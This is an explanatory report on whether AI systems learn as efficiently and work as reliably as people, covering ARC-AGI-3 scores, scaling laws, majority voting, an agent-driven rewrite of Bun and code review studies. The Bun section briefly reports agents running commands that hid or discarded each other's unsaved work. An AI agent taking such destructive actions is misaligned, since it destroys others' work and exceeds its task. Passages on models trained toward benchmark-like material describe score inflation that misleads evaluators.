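Once trained, a large model can learn some new tasks from a few examples. Suppose a company sorts complaints using codes it invented. If a user pastes four complaints and their codes into the prompt, followed by a fifth complaint, the model will often give the right code for the fifth. This is called in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so it can use the examples only while they remain in its context.

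A trained model can learn very efficiently from examples in its prompt, but it gains this ability only after slow learning from an enormous amount of text. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's amounts of text did not reliably learn from examples in the prompt. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for this ability appeared only after a model had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the number of words in a BabyLM training set.

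The children's learning may speed up for a similar reason, if they use the language they already know to learn more of it. Children begin to do this with a few million words, while models seem to need billions. Comparing a child with an untrained network therefore tells us little about how an adult and a trained model compare on the same new task, because both have already done their slow learning.

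### An unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, offers the best current comparison of this kind. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most a few keys and a pointer. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

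The score depends on how many actions the player takes. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the foundation compares an AI system's count on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)^2

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. A system earns a small bonus for beating the baseline, but its total for a game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. To limit costs, the foundation stops a system that uses more than five times as many actions as a person typically would.

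*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score counts only actions in the game, not how long the player thinks. The score therefore measures how much a player learns from each thing it tries, which is close to sample efficiency.

### What 100% means for people

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. It paid members of the public to play, and ten people tried each game without any preparation. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level, though for many games six or more did. The 100% figure doesn't mean that each person can solve every game.

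The baseline is also better than the average player. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they took and uses someone near the middle as the baseline, which leaves out anyone who got stuck. If six of ten players finished a game at the baseline and the other four scored nothing, the average score would be 60%.

The games are not a random sample of puzzles either. The foundation tested 414 candidates and sent back for revision any that too few people could solve, but it had no similar rule for AI systems. This selection effect favours people, like the one that may operate in the labour market.

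### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. By September, the best score with comparable software was 62.7%.

| Released or reported | Model | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
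| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

All four scores come from games that the foundation keeps off the public internet. A score of 62.7% could mean that GPT-6 Astra finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on most levels and failed the rest.

A harness is the software that sends a model each picture of the game and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare, came from different harnesses. The fair comparison uses the same harness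 for both models, with Astra at 62.7% and Sol at 7.8%.

The higher score may be more relevant for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI had already shown in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so it did not design them for this test.

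Models can score much higher with software built for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the success on the first game came from the people who wrote the harness, so the foundation leaves such results out of its official ranking.

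ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure probably refers to the Provider Adapter, since a system that used so few actions should score far more than 62.7%. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

This comparison calls for caution because Astra may have had more relevant practice than the human players. The foundation believes developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on material resembling its two earlier tests. When it gave one of those tests to Google's Gemini 3, the model used the test's standard colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned the code. The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones to prevent this, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of games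 of the same general kind. People who play video games have some practice too, though far less.

The other reason is cost. With the standard harness, the 55 games cost $26,000, or about $470 each. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so each attempt cost less than $25. Astra learns from few actions partly because it can do a lot of computing between them. The expense of that computing matters for an employer's budget, but it does not make Astra's learning less efficient in its use of examples.

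### Where people still have the advantage

People still need far less data than language models to learn from scratch. A child learns to speak and understand speech from a thousandth to a millionth of the words that a large model uses. These ratios overstate the child's advantage, because the child inherits a good way of learning, has other senses and ends up knowing much less. But these differences are unlikely to explain all of the advantage, since models trained on only as many words as a child hears still understand less than people do, and models have not shown the acceleration that Frank found in children.

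The evidence no longer shows that adults have a general advantage over trained models on tasks that are new to both. In March 2026, results on the ARC-AGI-3 games seemed to show an enormous human advantage. Six months later, the best model needed about as few actions as people when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The games are short, have clear rules and give immediate feedback on every action. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a player can learn from the slower, vaguer feedback that people get when learning a job.

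It also does not test whether the learning lasts. A person who has worked out how to play a game will usually remember a week later. A model that has worked it out in its context has to do so again in the next conversation, unless software saves its notes or a developer trains it further. People may therefore still need fewer examples to learn something permanently, even where a model can match them within one conversation. Whether this makes people more reliable at work is a separate question.

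## Would learning from less data make AI systems more reliable?

Learning from less data would not necessarily make an AI system more reliable. The argument that it would is based on rare situations. A driving system encounters ordinary traffic constantly and soon learns to handle it. Its remaining failures come mostly from situations it has seldom encountered, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. Because these situations provide few examples, a system that can learn from only a few should fail less often in them. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) notes that recorded driving data covers many low-risk conditions but very few risky ones.

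Suppose a developer has a million examples. A situation that makes up one in 1,000 of them appears 1,000 times, and one that makes up one in 100,000 appears ten times. A learner that needs 1,000 examples of each situation will fail at everything rarer than one in 1,000, while one that needs ten will fail only at situations rarer than one in 100,000.

How much this helps depends on how often such rare situations come up. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked this out for a simple case. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns each skill after seeing *τ* examples that use it, and that the *k*-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*z*). With *D* examples in total, the model learns roughly the first (*D*/*τ*)^(1/(1+*z*)) skills. The skills it has not learned then come up in a share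 of cases proportional to

(*D*/*τ*)^(−*a*), where *a* = *z*/(1 + *z*)

Only the ratio *D*/*τ* matters, so a learner that needs a tenth of the examples per skill does as well as one with ten times the data. When *z* is smaller, rare skills make up more of the work. A smaller *z* also lowers *a*, so the error falls more slowly as *D*/*τ* grows. A given gain in efficiency therefore reduces failures less when more of them lie in rare cases.

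Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of known frequency. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average error fell smoothly. Real language models fit the idea less well, because their predictions of most words improved at several model sizes. A single prediction therefore probably draws on several skills.

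The order in which models learn tasks may not depend only on frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how fast error falls with more training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A language model might therefore handle a rare task if it has already learned the parts from common ones.

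### Rare facts

Examples of a fact are easier to count in training data than examples of a skill. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten such documents and over 55% of those with 10,000. A thousand times as many documents reduced the error rate from about 75% to about 45%, a gain of about 0.2 nines of reliability.

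To check whether questions about rare facts were simply harder, the researchers deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, they estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to do well on rare facts.

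People in the same study were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, but they could read the relevant text as they answered, so the result doesn't measure how well people remember rare facts. The models' accuracy also depended much less on the number of relevant training documents when software found one for them to read. So looking things up can replace efficient learning when someone has written the answer down.

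### How many nines would it add?

The size of the benefit depends on the exponent *a*. If error is proportional to *D*^(−*a*), one more nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in error, takes 10^(1/*a*) times as much data. That is 100 times as much if *a* is 0.5, but ten billion times as much if *a* is 0.1. A learner 10,000 times as efficient would cut its error 100-fold if *a* is 0.5, but only 2.5-fold if *a* is 0.1.

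*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported that older theories predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but found that the real values, which vary between kinds of data, had to be measured. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) projected that reaching its target accuracy would take 33 times as much data for speech recognition and 971 times as much for models that predict text letter by letter.

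Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent for large language models is about one-third whatever the text. The original measurements for the Chinchilla family of models gave 0.28, and a later analysis of the same models gave 0.37. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the exponent depends on two properties of the text: how quickly the connections between words fade with distance, and how much each additional word of context helps to predict the next. In their account, more data lets a model detect fainter connections between words that are further apart. They calculated exponents of 0.185 for simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and small models trained on each kind of text roughly matched these values.

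| Exponent | Where the value comes from | Data needed for one more nine | Error reduction if 10,000 times as efficient | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Older theory | 100 times | 100-fold | 2.0 |
| 0.33 | Large language models | 1,000 times | 22-fold | 1.3 |
| 0.185 | Small models, simple stories | 250,000 times | 5.5-fold | 0.7 |
| 0.141 | Small models, Wikipedia | 12 million times | 3.7-fold | 0.6 |
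| 0.1 | Illustration | 10 billion times | 2.5-fold | 0.4 |

A child learns language from a thousandth to a millionth of the words that a large model uses. This advantage would add between one and two nines of reliability with an exponent of one-third, and less than one with an exponent of 0.141.

These figures assume that a more efficient learner has the same exponent but gets more from each example. Liu and Gore expect improvements to current models to work this way, by changing the constant in front of the power law. But Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether another kind of learner could have a larger exponent. Such a learner's advantage would grow with experience, as children's did in Frank's study of word learning. If people had an exponent of 0.5 and models 0.25, the next nine of reliability would take people 100 times as much experience and models 10,000 times as much.

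### Why prediction error is a poor guide to failure

The exponents for language models describe test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of unfamiliar text. An employer cares about how often the model fails at a task. If a model writes a 500-word invoice and gets one digit of the total wrong, its average loss hardly changes, but the invoice is useless.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models to see how the two are related. The average error on 17 tasks followed

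task error = *ε* − *k* × e^(−*γL*)

where *L* is the loss and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The formula predicted a larger model's average error to within one percentage point, but errors on individual tasks were hard to predict. Because some loss would remain even with unlimited data, the formula implies a minimum task error. If that minimum were 5% for some task, a model could never reach two nines on it by learning from text more efficiently.

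Studies of driving come closer to measuring failures. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured the distance between the end of a model's predicted path and where the car actually went, and found scaling exponents of around 0.4. Starting from 8,192 hours of driving data, a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 3% improvement about 29,000. With an exponent of 0.4 alone, the first 4,000 hours would reduce the error by about 15%, which suggests that much of the remaining error would not shrink with more data of the same kind.

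*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) counted collisions in simulation. For most manoeuvres, collisions also fell roughly as a power of the amount of data. Reversing was so rare that its results were very noisy. Failures in rare situations matter most to the argument, but their rarity also makes them the hardest to measure.

### Sutskever's claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry less of what they learn over to new situations. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make.

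Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career.

Sutskever argued that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, which are recent. If people are still reliable and learn quickly in those fields, they probably have a better general method of learning than AI systems do.

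This is a reasonable argument that people learn well, but it treats reliability and quick learning as parts of one ability without showing that either produces the other. Sutskever cited no measurements and declined to describe the principle he thinks is missing. Part of his claim also became weaker within a year, when GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people if it could keep its earlier reasoning.

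One of Sutskever's own examples doesn't fit the argument from rare cases well. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. Fixing bugs is one of the tasks models practise most, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause. Sutskever suggested that developers may choose training exercises that resemble the published tests, which would raise test scores more than everyday performance.

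### Ten hours of driving practice

Sutskever said in the interview that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, a point he attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. At 30 miles an hour, that is 300 miles. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are about 900,000 times that.

The ratio exaggerates the difference. Waymo's total measures service on the road, not the practice its system needed, and a teenager starts with years of experience in seeing and moving. Sutskever thought his ability to recognise cars at age five was already good enough for driving. A teenager with ten hours of practice can operate a car but is not yet a reliable driver, and new drivers crash considerably more often than experienced ones.

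Rare accidents are better evidence for the value of human learning. Drivers in the United States are involved in a fatal crash about once every 59 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so about one driver in a hundred would be involved in a fatal crash in their lifetime. These crashes are too rare for drivers to learn to avoid them from their own experience of one. Drivers must either generalise from near misses and warnings, which is a benefit of efficient learning, or rely on roads and cars that leave them time to recover, whether or not they learn efficiently.

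Waymo also shows that a machine can become reliable without learning efficiently. Its cars have together driven as far as about 450 people do in a lifetime, and its engineers can use what happens to one car to improve all of them. This approach works when many copies of a system do the same job and the company can record their failures. It doesn't work for a small firm's unusual contracts, of which only a few dozen examples may exist anywhere, so learning from less data matters most in work like that.

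People don't become reliable at difficult jobs after a few examples. Airline pilots in the United States generally need 1,500 hours of flying, and surgeons train for at least five years after medical school. A machine might need much more practice than that, so people may still learn more from each example, but fast learning alone cannot explain their reliability.

Training can also provide more examples of rare cases than real life does. A pilot may never have an engine fail in flight but regularly rehearses it in a simulator. Developers can do the same for a driving system by simulating a thousand versions of a hazard that cars have met only once. This weakens the inference that a system will have few examples of a hazard to learn from because the hazard is rare in the world, at least for hazards that someone has thought to simulate.

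### Learning from one correction at work

A new employee whose manager corrects a mistake often doesn't repeat it. Patel thinks this is the main reason people are more useful than models. In a June 2025 essay that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Dwarkesh on slow AI take-off* (2025), he rated models five out of ten at simple tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He accepted that a model might start out better than an average person, but said it did not improve with feedback as a person would.

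Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why feedback in a chat doesn't change a model's parameters. Developers adjust them in large batches before release. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones, while the neocortex changes gradually, more like an artificial network. Current language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

Suppose a job has 100 local rules, each of which comes up once a month. A worker who needs one correction per rule makes 100 mistakes in the first month and none after that. A model that retains no corrections makes 100 mistakes a month, or 1,200 a year. But the worker gets no correction in time for a situation that comes up once in 20 years. Learning on the job prevents repeated mistakes, but it prevents a first disaster only if the worker can apply a lesson from a milder case.

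Developers try to make up for this by training models in advance on particular tools. Patel (2025) objected in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argued that this advance training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

Written notes are a partial substitute. Software can save a correction and put it in the model's context next time, but this helps only if the model recognises when the note applies. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* says that earlier models often brought up irrelevant notes, while newer ones use them better. It predicts that notes will become quite useful as a form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027. One advantage of notes over human memory is that a company can give the same note to every copy of the model at once.

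### Slips that more learning won't prevent

A nurse who forgets a dose already knows when to give it, so another thousand examples of correct dosing would not help. If a worker makes mistakes at 1% of steps for lack of knowledge and at another 0.1% through carelessness, even perfect learning would raise reliability only from 98.9% to 99.9%, a gain of about one nine.

Models fail in ways that look similar. An agent that completes a task in three of five identical attempts can evidently do it, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain the other two failures. But a half-learned skill might work only some of the time, in which case more examples or a better learner would help. Repeating each task after further training on similar tasks would show how much of the inconsistency goes away.

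### Learning to recognise a mistake

Efficient learning might also improve error correction, because people have to learn to recognize mistakes. After a colleague explains once that kidney disease can change the right dose of a drug, a junior doctor may notice when other prescriptions, including those for different drugs, don't account for it.

Models can also learn to notice their own mistakes, but the known examples took a lot of data. Hu and colleagues used thousands of recordings of recoveries to teach one model to notice more of its mistakes. A model that learned as much from a few dozen could adapt much faster to a new job and the mistakes that come with it.

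In the simple model, then, better learning would lower the raw error rate and raise the repair share. If it cut errors tenfold and also raised the repair share from 50% to 90%, unrepaired mistakes would fall 50-fold, a gain of 1.7 nines compared with one nine from the tenfold cut alone. The benefit is likely to be smallest in the rarest situations, where a worker who doesn't know what to do is also unlikely to notice that something has gone wrong.

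Noticing mistakes can in turn speed up learning. Sutskever attributed the teenage driver's quick progress to a value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that the last few moves were bad without finishing the game. A learner driver senses a bad turn immediately and can adjust the next one. A model whose training scores only the finished task gets one signal after thousands of steps. Sutskever thinks that a value function would make such training more efficient, but that a model could eventually learn the same things without one.

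This makes it hard to tell how much of human reliability comes from error correction and how much from efficient learning. A driver who notices every bad turn, for example, corrects more mistakes at the time and also learns to make fewer of them.

### Experiments that vary data efficiency

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies how data-efficient learners are and then counts their rare, serious failures. The closest study, *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), examined how well models perform on unfamiliar data. It used 14 datasets covering three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, telling positive reviews from negative ones, and finding answers in a passage.

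They made models more data-efficient in three ways. They then took models that were equally accurate on data like their training examples and compared their accuracy on data from other sources, for example by training on film reviews and testing on Amazon reviews.

| Change to the model | Needed fewer examples? | More accurate on unfamiliar data? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the task as a natural-language prompt | Yes, with little training data | On average, with little training data |
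| Using a larger model | Yes, on all three tasks | On average, for reviews only |
| Pretraining on more text | Yes, on all three tasks | On average, for reviews and sentence pairs but not for finding answers |

More data-efficient models sometimes did worse. When the researchers trained models on single sentences from reviews and tested them on whole paragraphs, larger models did worse than smaller ones that were equally accurate on sentences. The larger models had learned sentences better but were no better at handling longer text.

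This is evidence against a general rule that data-efficient models are more robust, but it is only a limited test of the argument from rare cases. Liu and colleagues compared models of equal accuracy, which leaves out the most direct benefit of efficiency, higher accuracy from the same data. Their models were also small by current standards. In addition, average accuracy on unfamiliar data can improve while the worst failures remain.

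Research on robot control shows that a system can become more robust without becoming a more efficient learner. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simulated robots on deliberately difficult conditions. When the physics changed, they matched or outperformed robots trained with rival methods on average, even when some rivals had twice as much training data. *VIGOR* (2026) made a controller cope with visual distractions that were not in its training, and it learned about as efficiently as the method it was based on. Both papers improved robustness by varying the training conditions.

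Researchers could test the argument more directly on the artificial problem that Michaud and colleagues used, because the frequency of every subtask is known. They could give the same examples to several learners that differ in efficiency and count each one's failures on common and rare subtasks separately. If the argument is right, the learners should differ little on the common subtasks, but the more efficient ones should succeed on much rarer subtasks than the others do.

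## How far do outside checks and redesigned work make AI systems reliable?

A company that cannot make a model learn better can still change the work around it. People became safer in factories and aircraft partly because employers added guards, checks and procedures designed around the mistakes people make. If such measures explain much of human reliability, then measures designed around the mistakes AI systems make should make those systems far more reliable, without any change to the models.

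### Asking several times and taking a vote

One simple check is to have a model attempt the same step several times and keep the most common answer. Suppose that a model errs at 1% of steps. If it makes three independent attempts, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

chance of a wrong majority = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Success on a 100-step task then rises from 37% to 97%, and each step gains 1.5 nines.

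If half of the errors are shared, all three attempts go wrong together on 0.5% of steps. Voting removes nearly all of the other errors but none of these, so the majority is still wrong on about 0.51% of steps. The success rate over 100 steps then reaches only 60%, and the gain shrinks to 0.3 of a nine. Even a thousand attempts per step would raise the success rate only to 61%.

Attempts by a single model tend to share errors because some questions are harder for it than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that with more attempts, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. If a model answers a sum correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over many numbers, voting will find the right answer. But if it gives the same wrong number the other 60% of the time, voting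 will almost always pick that number.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a failed attempt to remedy this in competition mathematics by telling each voter to use a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Using different models should help more, but their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

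Statisticians convert this overlap into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always err together. With a correlation of 0.3, eight voters provide as much information as 2.6 independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that figure above 3.3.

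In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models which of two replies was better. Two of their tests appear below.

| Voters and test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Average accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the majority |
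|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, general replies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| The same three models, safety of replies | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68.0% |
| Six leading and five small open-weight models, general replies | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

If three voters were each 92% accurate and made errors independently, their majority would be wrong about 1.8% of the time. The majority of the three leading models was wrong 6.7% of the time, so voting improved their reliability by less than a tenth of a nine. In the safety test, the majority vote was less accurate than the average voter.

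Adding small models made the errors more varied, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the larger panel did slightly worse than the three leading models alone. A high number of effective votes therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate majority. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that the majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An employer would need an answer key to identify that model in advance.

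Agreement among models can also be misleading. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Panels of people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of question, about twice as many as the models. That estimate treats the people as interchangeable, so it would miss any groups who tend to make the same mistakes.

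How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to difficult science questions. Among comparisons in which at least one of the two models was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs. A company could therefore gain a good deal by measuring this overlap on its own work before choosing the models that will vote.

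### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked extremely well in at least one case. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Earlier research had found that leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks when asked for the whole solution at once.

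Meyerson and colleagues made a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software put into the next request. The requests left out all older moves, which limited the irrelevant text that could cause errors.

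For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini, made roughly one error in a thousand answers of ordinary length. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to one in a billion, a gain of six nines per step, and the chance of any mistake in the whole task to about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

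The software also threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The system then completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. People supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move had one right answer in a fixed format, which let software count votes by exact match. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate on sample moves and choose the required voting lead before the full run, in which votes alone decided the moves. The moves were also similar in difficulty, and in a trial of 10,000 moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong.

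Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. If the model's most common answer on that move had been wrong, more votes would have made failure more certain, and that one error would have ruined the task. Office work probably contains many steps where the most common answer is wrong, for example because an instruction is ambiguous and the model misreads it the same way in most attempts.

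Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle perfectly. They chose it to test whether models could follow a known plan for a very long time. It is not yet known whether important real tasks can be split into such small steps. They have tried having models do the splitting, but that work is preliminary and covers only multiplying large numbers.

### Tests that check a program

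Programming is the real work most like the puzzle, because automatic tests can run a program and check whether it does what it should. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project that relied on such tests. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He estimated that the job would take a small team a year. Agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of it in 11 days.

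Bun's tests were already written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the old version and the new one. They contained about a million assertions, which are checks that the program does what it must. The old code also served as a very detailed specification. A company that asks agents to build something new starts without existing tests or old code.

Besides the tests, two further copies of Claude checked each piece of code for faults. They saw the change but none of the first agent's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found that new code the compiler had accepted would release the same piece of memory twice. Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days.

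When something went wrong, Sumner changed the process rather than correcting the code by hand. Soon after the full run began, agents sharing one copy of the project ran commands that hid or discarded each other's unsaved work. He removed this source of danger by banning those commands and dividing the agents among four separate copies.

The new version soon went into wide use. Sumner reported that Anthropic was already shipping it in Claude Code, its programming agent, and that hardly anyone had noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supported Sumner's statement that it was already shipping.

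His account is good evidence that agents can do a very large job when strong checks are in place. But he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he doesn't separate how much the tests contributed from how much the reviewers, the compiler or his own supervision did. Even a million assertions don't catch everything. The old version of Bun had the same tests, and its developers were still fixing crashes and memory leaks that had reached users.

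### Reviewing twice as much code

Most companies also rely on people to review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per developer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which becomes part of the product when it is merged. The company nearly reached the goal after ten months. By then, it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

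The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automatic reviewers soon reviewed more of the changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates at which developers reversed or later fixed merged changes stayed flat.

This suggests that the company absorbed far more AI-written code without a visible fall in quality. In the simple model of mistakes and repairs, weaker human review would lower the repair share. Either something else compensated, such as fewer errors in the code or better automatic review, or more errors got through and nobody had found them by April 2026. Most of the AI-written code was only a few months old, and developers usually reverse a change only when someone notices a problem.

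If the reversal rate stays flat while the number of changes doubles, the number of reversals roughly doubles too. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

### When checking costs more than doing the work

Checking takes time, and on some tasks it takes so long that people would do better to do the work themselves. Suppose that a person needs time *W* to do a task and time *C* to check an agent's version, and that the agent succeeds with probability *s*. If the person finds every failure and redoes that work by hand, the average time is *C* + (1 − *s*)*W*. This is less than *W* only if

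*C* < *s* × *W*

The same condition applies if the agent retries until its work passes, provided the attempts are independent and computing is free. The table shows the results for the earlier example of an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours and a Weibull *k* of 0.6.

| Time a person needs for the task | Agent's chance of success | Longest check that saves time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 84% | 10 minutes |
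| 2 hours | 50% | 1 hour |
| 20 hours | 6% | about 75 minutes |

The 20-hour task is ten times as long as the 2-hour one, but the time available to check it is only slightly longer. Reading 20 hours of work properly could easily take more than 75 minutes. An automatic test, once written, takes almost none of a person's time, so it can make even an agent that usually fails worth using.

The calculation assumes that the check finds every error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers checked draft briefs before they went to a client, and 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, reviewers looked up at least one figure in the source material in all 40 reviews. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, reviewers looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

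Trusting the draft too much saved 21 minutes of checking on average. But the experiment's instructions counted each missed error as 600 minutes, so missed errors added 135 minutes per draft. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it, so the missed errors all came from not looking up such a line. Because the time values came from the instructions, the result illustrates the trade-off but doesn't estimate it for any real office.

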